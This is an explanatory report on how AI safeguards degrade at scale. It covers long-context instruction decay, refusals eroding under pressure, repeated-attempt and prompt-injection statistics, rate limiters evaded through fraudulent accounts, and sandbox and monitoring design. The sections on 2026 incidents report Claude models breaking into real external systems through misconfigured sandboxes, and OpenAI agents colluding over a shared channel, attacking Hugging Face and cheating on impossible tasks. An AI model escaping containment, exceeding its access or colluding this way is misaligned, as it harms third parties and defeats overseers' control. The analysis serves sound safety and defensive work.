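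Reminding models of a rule helps, which suggests that they often lose track of rules they can still follow. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, models received up to six formatting requirements over a 20-turn conversation. The share they followed fell from 81% to 64%, but repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised it by an average of 22 percentage points. In a 2026 test with 50-turn conversations, accuracy fell by more than 11% for a single requirement and by more than 38% for several at once. Replacing a requirement midway returned accuracy to its starting level, but it then fell faster than before.

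Most of these requirements concerned style and format, and models may keep following prohibitions for longer. In another 2026 study, models given a demanding second task followed formatting rules 2–21% less often but broke prohibitions about as often as before. However, nobody in the study pressed the models to break the prohibitions, as a user seeking a harmful answer might.

Since its statement, OpenAI has announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. That figure covers conversations of all lengths.

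OpenAI later addressed length more directly by giving ChatGPT "safety summaries" that carry relevant context forward. *Our commitment to community safety* explains that a message can seem harmless by itself but form part of a worrying pattern within a conversation or across several. OpenAI reports that safe-response performance on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in those involving suicide and self-harm. These are relative gains, so they don't show how many unsafe responses remain. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could affect every later response.

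### Refusal rates as inputs grow

Hadeliya and colleagues measured how input length affects agents. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of filler to each task. (A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.) They also gave the agents harmless versions of the tasks to see whether they could still do the work. The table shows the results with random filler placed after the task.

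| Model | Stated context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rise from about 5% to about 40% | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fall from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Dip slightly, then jump near the window's limit | Falls by 10 percentage points |
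| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Stay very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The figure for Grok 4 Fast is a range because the paper is inconsistent. Its abstract gives 10%, but its results section describes the rate as halving.

A lower refusal rate is dangerous only if the agent can still do the task. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast couldn't complete even harmless tasks, so it wasn't capable of helping with harmful ones either. Inputs between 5,000 and about 50,000 tokens are more worrying, because its refusals had begun to decline but its performance still held up. DeepSeek-V3.1 also completed somewhat more of the harmful tasks as the filler grew to 50,000 tokens.

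A higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean better protection. Hadeliya and colleagues think something other than safety training may have triggered some of the extra refusals, and a confused model might decline almost anything. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate was lower again at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. A small share of refusals came after the agent had started work, when it might already have gathered information or taken an action.

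*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested whether agents that refuse a dangerous request keep refusing under continued pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B later completed the request unsafely in 10% or less of the runs in which they had first refused. The rate was 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 52% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Llama 3.3 came out about a year before Mistral Large 3, so newer models are not always better at maintaining a refusal.

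Tests that stop at the first reply can understate the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 refused at first in 76% of runs and GPT-4o in 57%, a gap of 19 points. Opus 4.6 later gave way in 8% of the runs it had first refused, while GPT-4o did so in more than a quarter of its own. Opus 4.6 therefore kept refusing in about 70% of all runs and GPT-4o in less than 43%, a gap of about 27 points or more.

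If a model fails to refuse only because the input is long, the failure is saturation by the quiet-day test, since the model would have refused the same request in a short conversation. If a user talks the model out of refusing, the failure is closer to deception. *BLINDSPOT* combines long runs with pressure, so its results don't separate the two kinds of failure.

### Monitors that read long transcripts

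A monitor has to find a few suspicious lines in a transcript that may be hundreds of pages long. Kutomanov describes a similar task in the NoLiMa benchmark, where a model must find a fact whose wording doesn't overlap with the question. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their scores on short inputs, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. These results are a reason to test monitors on long transcripts, but they don't show how often monitors would miss suspicious lines, because the models were older and were answering questions.

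A company can shorten the monitor's input by splitting each transcript into parts, but the monitor may then miss harm that is visible only across several parts, like the summary file built from private invoices in the earlier experiment on approval prompts. Each part also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, and these errors are independent, it wrongly flags about 10% of harmless ten-part transcripts.

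Monitors may also struggle when they have many rules to check. Kutomanov cites a study by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model rated 66% of the responses as following all ten, but only 21% passed an exact check by a program.

### How many instructions a model can follow

Companies put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of single harmful requests without a system prompt or classifiers, and to 99.5% with the prompt used on Anthropic's website. The prompt therefore removed about nine-tenths of the failures. This protection could weaken if a prompt contains more rules than the model can follow.

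In 2025 Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured how performance changes as instructions accumulate. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, each of which counted as one instruction. Even the best model included only 68% of the words at 500. Kutomanov summarises the three patterns they found:

- **Threshold.** Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost perfect up to a critical number of instructions, then declined quickly and became erratic.
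- **Linear.** GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy at a steady rate.
- **Exponential.** GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost accuracy fastest at the beginning.

In the threshold pattern, a model fails abruptly, so a developer who tested it with a short list of rules would get no warning. When the models failed at high numbers of instructions, they mostly left words out. If a model left out a safety rule in this way, the response would show no visible error.

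*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found different curves with more varied instructions. The table adds the average number of instructions followed, which is the percentage followed multiplied by the number given.

| Model | 1 given | 5 given | 16 given | 20 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% (4.1) | 62% (9.9) | 60% (12.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% (4.1) | 54% (8.6) | 43% (8.7) |
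| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% (4.2) | 26% (4.1) | 20% (4.0) |

GPT-5-mini followed about four instructions whether it received five, 16 or 20, much as a reviewer with a fixed capacity leaves the excess unchecked. As the list grew, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed more instructions but a smaller share of them. Part of the decline occurred because some instructions, especially one requiring a particular data format, made others harder to follow.

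Kutomanov defines a model's instruction capacity as the number of rules it can follow at a stated accuracy, which is close to how capacity is defined for a human reviewer. The experiment used the simplest possible rules, each telling the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. In 642,430 trials, GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy. When every word in the text needed replacing, its capacity fell to 18 or 19. The load from a given number of rules therefore depends on how often they apply.

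The choice of measure can make a gradual decline look like a collapse. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay and counted the responses that followed every rule. According to Kutomanov, hardly any did by 80 rules. But a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of its responses, if its errors were independent. Counting only the responses that follow every rule is still the right measure where breaking any single rule could cause serious harm.

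All of these experiments concern rules in a prompt, and their results apply directly to system prompts and to a monitor's list of things to flag. Refusal training changes the model itself, so its rules don't take up space in the prompt, and there is only indirect evidence that many instructions weaken this training.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to get a prohibited response succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

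1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, this is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. After 1,000 attempts it is more than 99.99%.

Real safeguards don't protect equally against every request. Suppose instead that p varies from one request to another, with the same average of 1%, according to a distribution called Beta(1, 99). Half of the requests then have a chance below 0.7% per attempt, while about 5% have a chance above 3%. The density of this distribution is 99(1 − p)⁹⁸, and a request with chance p survives k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Multiplying the two and integrating over all values of p gives the share of requests against which the safeguard still holds:

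99/(99 + k)

| Attempts at each request | Still holding if p is always 1% | Still holding if p varies | Average chance of success on the next attempt, among requests still holding (p varies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 0.91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | Practically none | 1% | 0.01% |

The last column shows why the decline is slow. The safeguard soon fails on the requests it handles worst, leaving the ones it handles best. The average chance that an attempt succeeds therefore falls, even though no safeguard has become stronger.

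For large k, the share of requests still refused after k attempts is roughly 99/k, so ten times as many attempts reduce it by a factor of about ten. This is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If p were the same for every request, the share would fall exponentially and far more steeply, as the first column of percentages shows.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this reasoning to explain a pattern in earlier experiments. When models made repeated attempts at a set of problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts. The same happened when researchers repeatedly tried to get models to answer prohibited requests. Once most requests have succeeded, that logarithm nearly equals the share that have not. Schaeffer and colleagues explain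 that the chance of failing every attempt at any one problem falls exponentially as attempts increase, but a few problems with extremely low chances of success dominate the average failure rate and make it fall as a power law.

The share of requests still blocked after repeated attempts falls more slowly when more requests have a near-zero chance of succeeding on each attempt. If these chances follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the share eventually falls in proportion to k⁻ᵃ, where k is the number of attempts. When a is 0.5, more requests have near-zero chances than when a is 1, so ten times as many attempts reduce the share to about a third of its earlier value instead of a tenth.

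A slow average decline isn't reassuring if the requests that succeed early are also the most harmful. The calculation also assumes that attempts don't improve, but p rises if an attacker learns from each failure and falls if the company repairs weaknesses as it finds them.

### Success rates in published tests

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results by number of attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The agent has to ignore a third party, rather than refuse a user's harmful request, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same. The security firm Gray Swan ran the tests in the table. The figures for Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. They aren't directly comparable with the rest because Gray Swan has since changed its scenarios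 and attacks.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | Prediction for the highest count if p never varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – | 1.5% |

In every row, the measured rate is lower than the simple formula predicts, as expected if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For Opus 4.5, a Beta(1, b) distribution of success rates across scenarios, with a mean of 4.7%, predicts 33% after ten attempts, almost exactly the measured figure. It predicts 83% after 100 attempts, well above the measured 63%, so the scenarios must have varied even more than that distribution allows.

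Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest of the other companies' models in the newer tests, with an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts. Most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's lead is large, but an automated attacker can make many more than 15 attempts.

Anthropic also reports tests with 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios using earlier Claude models, ran it against newer ones, and later built a stronger version. Each attacker was tested against the models with and without "probes", which check incoming material for signs of injected instructions before the agent acts on it. The results below are for Fable 5.1.

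| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 9.3% | 31 of 40 |
| Original | On | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger | Off | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger | On | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

The probes cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of about 4.5 against both attackers. Against the original attacker, they protected 13 more scenarios through all 200 attempts. Against the stronger one, they protected only two more, because the remaining success rate of 12.8% per attempt was still high enough for at least one of the 200 attempts to succeed in almost every scenario. A company that published only the rate per attempt would report about the same improvement against both attackers.

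Success rates again vary widely between scenarios. If every scenario had a 2.05% chance of success per attempt, an attacker making 200 attempts at each would succeed at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the original attacker did so in 18. Anthropic regards both tests as more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the target and risks detection with each attempt.

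Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards. Fable 5.1 showed the opposite pattern, resisting attacks far better in computer use than in coding. In its computer-use tests, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two of 14 scenarios. Different attackers and test conditions may explain some of this reversal.

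A test in which every attack fails does not rule out a low success rate. In tests of agents that browse the web, none of 1,100 attack attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, evaluators would still see no successes about a third of the time. The evaluators also developed these attacks against an older model, so the result shows less about attackers who adapt to the new one.

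### Why repeated attempts are not saturation

Repeated attempts can defeat a safeguard at any speed, whereas saturation depends on how much work arrives in a given time. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, whether they arrive in a minute or over a year. The safeguard is no more overloaded on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so less other traffic would not lower that chance.

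In the simple model, repeated attempts don't wear down the safeguard, but the chance that all of them fail shrinks with each new attempt. The safeguard has no capacity in requests per hour, but it can withstand only a limited number of attempts at a stated level of risk. For example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), a company that wants at least a 90% chance of no success can allow at most ten attempts.

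More computing power would let the same classifier process more requests per second without changing how it classifies any of them. Protection against repeated attempts improves only if each attempt becomes less likely to succeed or if something limits the number of attempts, such as a rate limit or an account ban. Repeated attempts can also cause saturation if they arrive fast enough to slow down a filter that fails open.

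### What stronger classifiers gain and cost

Lowering p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, proportionally increases the number of attempts a safeguard can withstand. An attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts if p is 1%, and after 693 if p is 0.1%. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 1,000 attempts would require a p of about 0.001%, one thousandth of the original 1%.

Tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks suggest that its classifiers have made a considerable difference. Two outside companies sent more than 13,000 requests in total and didn't obtain a working attack from the model alone. Dividing zero by the number of requests would give a misleadingly low estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds, because the requests weren't independent attempts at the same thing. An automated attacker from Gray Swan asked for information on 100 harmful topics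 and 100 "dual-use" topics, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful information on two topics, both dual-use.

Stronger classifiers also block more legitimate work. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is more capable in cybersecurity, and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests. The company reports that they wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes a similar margin as temporary while the company works to reduce false positives.

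Independent testers have recorded how often safety classifiers block requests to Claude Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in a general test of economically useful work, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions led to refusals. Blocking therefore mostly affects users in those fields, and an average over all requests would understate how often it happens to them.

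Instructions in the system prompt cause far fewer unnecessary refusals. Fable 5.1 refused no sensitive but acceptable requests without a system prompt, and 0.34% of them with the one on Anthropic's website. That increase is small given that the prompt removed nine-tenths of the failures on harmful requests. However, these tests left out the classifiers and used only single messages, so they don't show whether the instructions work as well late in a long conversation.

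Classifiers that block requests to prevent cyber misuse can also weaken protection against prompt injection, because the blocked requests go to an older model. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in place of Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came through one of those answers, and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The requests Opus 4.8 received may have been harder or easier, and in Gray Swan's broader benchmark, attacks succeeded about equally rarely against both models. But if Opus 4.8 is easier to attack, a classifier that blocks more requests will also make prompt injection more likely to succeed.

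## Rate limiters and sandboxes

A rate limiter counts requests to limit repeated attempts, and a sandbox restricts what a program can reach. Neither depends on what the request or program is for, and neither becomes less accurate as work piles up. Each works fully up to a limit, so its protection depends on where that limit is and whether there is a way around it.

### The token bucket

Many rate limiters use an algorithm called the token bucket, in which a token is a permit to send one request (not a piece of text). Each account has a bucket that holds up to B tokens. The limiter adds r tokens a minute until the bucket is full, and each request uses one. When the bucket is empty, the limiter rejects requests until it adds another token.

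An account starts with at most B tokens and gains at most rt more over t minutes, so the number of requests it can send in that time is at most

B + rt

If B is 20 and r is 5, the limit for an hour is 320 requests, of which 20 come from the full bucket and 300 from refills. The limiter admits no more than 320 whether the account tries to send 400 or 4,000.

B controls bursts and r controls the long-run rate. A simpler limiter might allow 300 requests in each clock hour and then reset its count. An account could then send 300 requests just before the hour and 300 just after it, for a total of 600 within a few minutes. The token bucket has the same long-run rate but allows at most 45 requests in any five minutes.

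Neither design caps the total number of attempts. If each attempt at a prohibited answer has an independent 1% chance of success, 320 attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. Refilling the bucket at five tokens an hour instead of five a minute would still allow 140 attempts in the first day, which give about a 76% chance of at least one success. A rate limit therefore delays a success, which helps only if the company uses the delay to notice the attempts and close the account.

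### One customer with thousands of accounts

If someone controls N accounts, their limit is N times as high:

N(B + rt)

In the example, a customer with ten accounts can make 3,200 requests an hour instead of 320, and a customer with 1,000 accounts can make 320,000. How well the limiter restrains one customer therefore depends on how well the company controls account creation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes a large-scale case of this problem. It reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Distillation means training a less capable model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

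That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Under the limits in the example, which are not Anthropic's, an account could send that many requests in a little over two hours. Spread over a month, they would be about 22 a day, which is unremarkable for someone who uses Claude at work. Some accounts were used much more heavily, though. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

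Banning accounts did not end the campaigns, because the services that resold access to Claude replaced each banned account with a new one. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The number of accounts in use equals the number opened per day multiplied by the average number of days each lasts, the same relationship that gives the length of a queue. If accounts lasted 20 days on average, the service would need to open 1,000 a day to keep 20,000 running. Halving either the opening rate or the average lifespan would halve the number in use.

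Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudulent accounts used most often. It has also built tools to find coordinated activity across accounts, since a request may look harmless on its own but not when hundreds of accounts send thousands like it. Unlike a simple count of requests, these tools have to judge patterns of use, so they can raise false alarms.

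Each account in the campaigns could stay within its limit while the company behind it far exceeded what one customer should get. The campaigns did not saturate the per-account limits, and the same requests would have passed on a quiet day. This failure is closer to deception, since the accounts hid who was using them. A limit on all accounts combined would hold regardless of the number of accounts, but the fraudulent traffic would then use up capacity that legitimate customers needed.

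### When the limiter itself fails

A large service runs on many servers, and an account's requests may reach any of them, so the servers keep the token counts in a shared data store. Before answering a request, a server checks the account's count there and subtracts a token. If the store crashes or responds too slowly, the server can't check whether the account has any tokens left and has to either admit the request anyway or reject it.

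Many engineers let the limiter fail open, because rejecting every request would turn a fault in a supporting component into a complete outage. Most requests come from customers who are well within their limits, so the service can often cope without limits for a few minutes. When the limiter exists to share capacity fairly or control costs, a short period without it usually does less damage than an outage.

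The argument is weaker when the limit protects against misuse. If the store fails, every account loses its limit at once. This may happen just when the limits are most needed, because a flood of requests produces a flood of lookups that can bring down the store. Clients that resend unanswered requests add to the load.

Engineers can make the failure less severe by having each server keep its own counts until the store recovers. If ten servers each apply the full limit, an account in the example would still be limited, but to 3,200 requests an hour, ten times the intended number. If each server instead allowed a tenth of the usual number, the total would match the intended limit, but an account whose requests all reached the same server would get only 32 an hour.

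### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox's isolation determines which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. A container restricts a program's view of a computer it shares with other programs, while a virtual machine gives the program a simulated computer of its own. A virtual machine is usually harder to break out of, because the agent has to get through the simulation as well as the operating system inside it.

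Sandboxes also limit memory, processing power and disk space so that one run can't take them from the others. A run that needs more than its share of processing power slows down, and one that needs too much memory usually crashes. Time limits end a run after a set period, even if the agent hasn't finished, which also limits how long it can look for a way out of the sandbox.

Too many runs don't normally weaken the isolation that sandboxes provide. If a group of computers has room for 1,000 sandboxes and all of them are in use, the next run waits or fails to start.

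For a single run, though, the protection is all or nothing. If the sandbox blocks 99 connections but misses one, the agent can still reach the internet. Over many runs, the important figure is the breach rate. If each run has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach, the formula for repeated attempts gives about a 63% chance of at least one breach in 10,000 runs. In 100,000 runs, the company should expect about ten breaches.

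Many faults belong to an environment and affect every run in it. Suppose a company uses 200 test environments, and each has a 0.5% chance of an undetected misconfiguration. The chance that at least one is misconfigured is 63%. A check that catches nine out of ten misconfigurations reduces that chance to about 10%. If the company then builds 2,000 environments with the same error rate and the same check, the chance is 63% again. Running each environment more often doesn't change these figures, but it gives agents more opportunities to exploit any fault.

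The harm from each breach can also grow. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of deploying agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. By May, Anthropic was routinely giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have rejected a year earlier. If better safeguards halve the rate of failures but wider access triples the damage from each one, the expected damage rises by half.

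### The sandbox incidents of 2026

In each of the four incidents that Anthropic found in its old transcripts, a Claude model was attempting a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and the model broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. The same outside partner had built all four exercises.

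The models ran without the classifiers that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products, because such evaluations are meant to measure what a model can do without them. That left Anthropic relying largely on the configuration of the environment. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also found that the classifiers in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, so either safeguard alone would probably have been enough.

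In OpenAI's July breach, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

None of these failures came from overloading a sandbox, so more capacity would not have prevented them. A single run in one of Anthropic's misconfigured environments would have had the same open connection, and the flaws in OpenAI's system would have existed with only one agent running.

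The large number of runs still made harm more likely. The three incidents found in Anthropic's first search involved six runs, or about one run for every 23,500 transcripts searched. The search included runs without internet access, so the rate among runs that actually had it must have been higher. Someone who tried one of these exercises a few dozen times might well have seen nothing wrong, but Anthropic notes that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

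METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that the agents that found the shared channel exchanged information and divided up work. One agent's discovery could therefore help hundreds of others, so a calculation that assumes the runs are independent would underestimate the danger.

Scale also made environments harder to check. The clearest evidence is the review backlog for Anthropic's training environments. Anthropic does not describe a similar backlog for the evaluations in the four incidents, and the problem there may have been neglect as much as volume. But its security team concluded in April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and that security had to grow with new infrastructure "rather than operate at a fixed capacity". Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

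Evaluators have to check the task as well as the sandbox, because an impossible task could give an agent a strong reason to look for a way out, even if they have found the sandbox to be secure. According to METR, many of the OpenAI agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. Anthropic has seen similar behaviour when a target is offline, and now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise can be solved.

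In OpenAI's case, the breach caused the overload. Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an internal team noticed an agent using the shared channel in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted only on 4 and 5 July, when the agents sent so much traffic that they crashed an internal service. The crash alerted OpenAI by accident, and a smaller group of agents might have gone on unnoticed. The activity that METR studied began a few days later, which shows that the crash did not lead to an adequate repair.

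### Checking the walls and watching the runs

Anthropic paused cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models while it added more safeguards. It now runs a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. A slow response delays the investigation but doesn't leave the agent running. In Anthropic's later tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, although the company already knew what to look for.

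Anthropic also requires evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. Software can do much of this quickly, for instance by confirming that an attempt to reach an outside address fails. It can keep up with a growing number of environments far better than a team of reviewers could. Such a check would have caught an open connection like those in the four incidents.

To find unknown flaws in a sandbox, Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test examine it and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. It recommends long tests, because a short one gives little evidence about thousands of later runs. If a model fails to escape in 1,000 independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the chance of escape per attempt is below 0.3%. At that rate, 10,000 runs could include 30 escapes. Showing with the same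 confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attempts, and closely supervising them would take a great deal of staff time.

Misconfigured sandboxes seem to be a more common problem at Anthropic than models breaking through sandbox software. When Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

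The company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training has since resumed, but some of these environments must stay out of use until someone reviews them by hand.

OpenAI has put more effort into safeguards that don't depend on one another. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October OpenAI went further and ended internet access for frontier models during training.

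The new design has three layers, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A sandbox limits each model's permissions, a virtual machine separates it from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. If each layer independently failed in 1% of runs, all three would fail together in one run in a million. A single fault that opened all three, such as a mistake in a shared configuration, would remove most of that benefit.

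OpenAI tests the layers by having its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the findings. The layers can therefore be breached, and OpenAI also monitors all the output of frontier models in research.

That monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, so watching 10,000 agents would take roughly as much as running another 2,000. Coverage grows with the load, provided that OpenAI keeps paying for the extra computing power. When the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes under a company rule to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

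### Stopping a run

Monitoring is of limited use if nobody can stop the agent. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment gained limited internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

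The quick acknowledgement suggests that staff were not overloaded. The mechanism for stopping the run failed, and more reviewers would not have fixed that.

In November OpenAI described a central system, Control Room, that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identity. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each of their programs.

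The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permission checks, which can briefly let a job continue after someone has ordered it to stop. OpenAI is working to remove the delay. If Control Room had worked in September, the whole sequence would have taken about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Detection would have taken up most of that time, so a faster stop would have made little further difference.

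A 35-second delay matters more when many agents work together. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. If each took an action every ten seconds, they could take 35,000 actions before the stop took full effect. Programs that the agents had already started might also keep running after the model's output stopped, unless the sandbox ended them too.

OpenAI faced the same choice with Control Room as designers face with a rate limiter that has lost its data store, and made the opposite decision. If the system breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes this as deliberate. An outage would stop all of OpenAI's frontier model research but would not directly cut off customers, whose requests run on separate infrastructure. That makes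 failing closed much easier to accept than it would be for a limiter in front of a public service.

Sandboxes restrict a model during only part of its development and use. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets its staff use it outside the research sandbox, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The company then relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring, because the model needs access that the sandbox blocked to do the work the company wants.

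## Designing oversight to degrade gradually

Once an agent works outside a sandbox, its owners depend more on checks that can become saturated. Adding capacity or reducing load makes saturation less frequent, but it will still happen sometimes, and the owners can decide beforehand which protection to give up when it does.

### Headroom

A review team needs more people than its average load would keep busy, because random arrivals bunch together. Call centres have long used the square-root staffing rule to estimate how many more. If the load would keep R reviewers busy on average, the team needs about

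R + β√R

reviewers. The number of items that need attention at any moment typically varies by about √R, and β is the number of such variations the team can absorb. The table sets β to 1 and assumes that each reviewer checks 20 actions an hour.

| Actions per hour | Reviewers kept busy (R) | Reviewers needed | Spare capacity | Actions that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 1 minute |
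| 180 | 9 | 12 | 25% | 27% | 16 seconds |
| 2,000 | 100 | 110 | 9% | 24% | 4 seconds |

Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity because independent bursts tend to cancel out. The rule doesn't allow for a burst with a single cause, like the blackout that made many Waymo cars request confirmation at once. If such a burst raises the load by 20%, the team of 12 receives 216 actions an hour and can check 240. The team of 110 receives 2,400 and can check only 2,200, so its backlog grows by 200 an hour. The larger team would need about 131 reviewers, 19% more, to be prepared for that surge.

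Keeping spare oversight capacity means paying staff for time that looks idle on an ordinary day, and managers may fill that time with other work. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight, but gives no figure for the maximum.

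Spare time doesn't guarantee careful checking either. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Suppose skipping a check saves a reviewer effort worth 10 cents, and the reviewer loses pay whenever a missed error comes to light. If one item in 100 contains an error, the threatened loss must exceed $10 to make checking worthwhile. If one in 10,000 does, the loss must exceed $1,000. An employer can only withhold pay that it has offered, so it would have to offer the reviewer more than $1,000.

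Bastani and Cachon argue that a rational employer may respond by accepting occasional failures, delaying the use of AI, or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The example leaves out that many reviewers also check carefully out of professional pride, but Bastani and Cachon don't think professional norms are enough when AI rarely fails.

### Load shedding and priority

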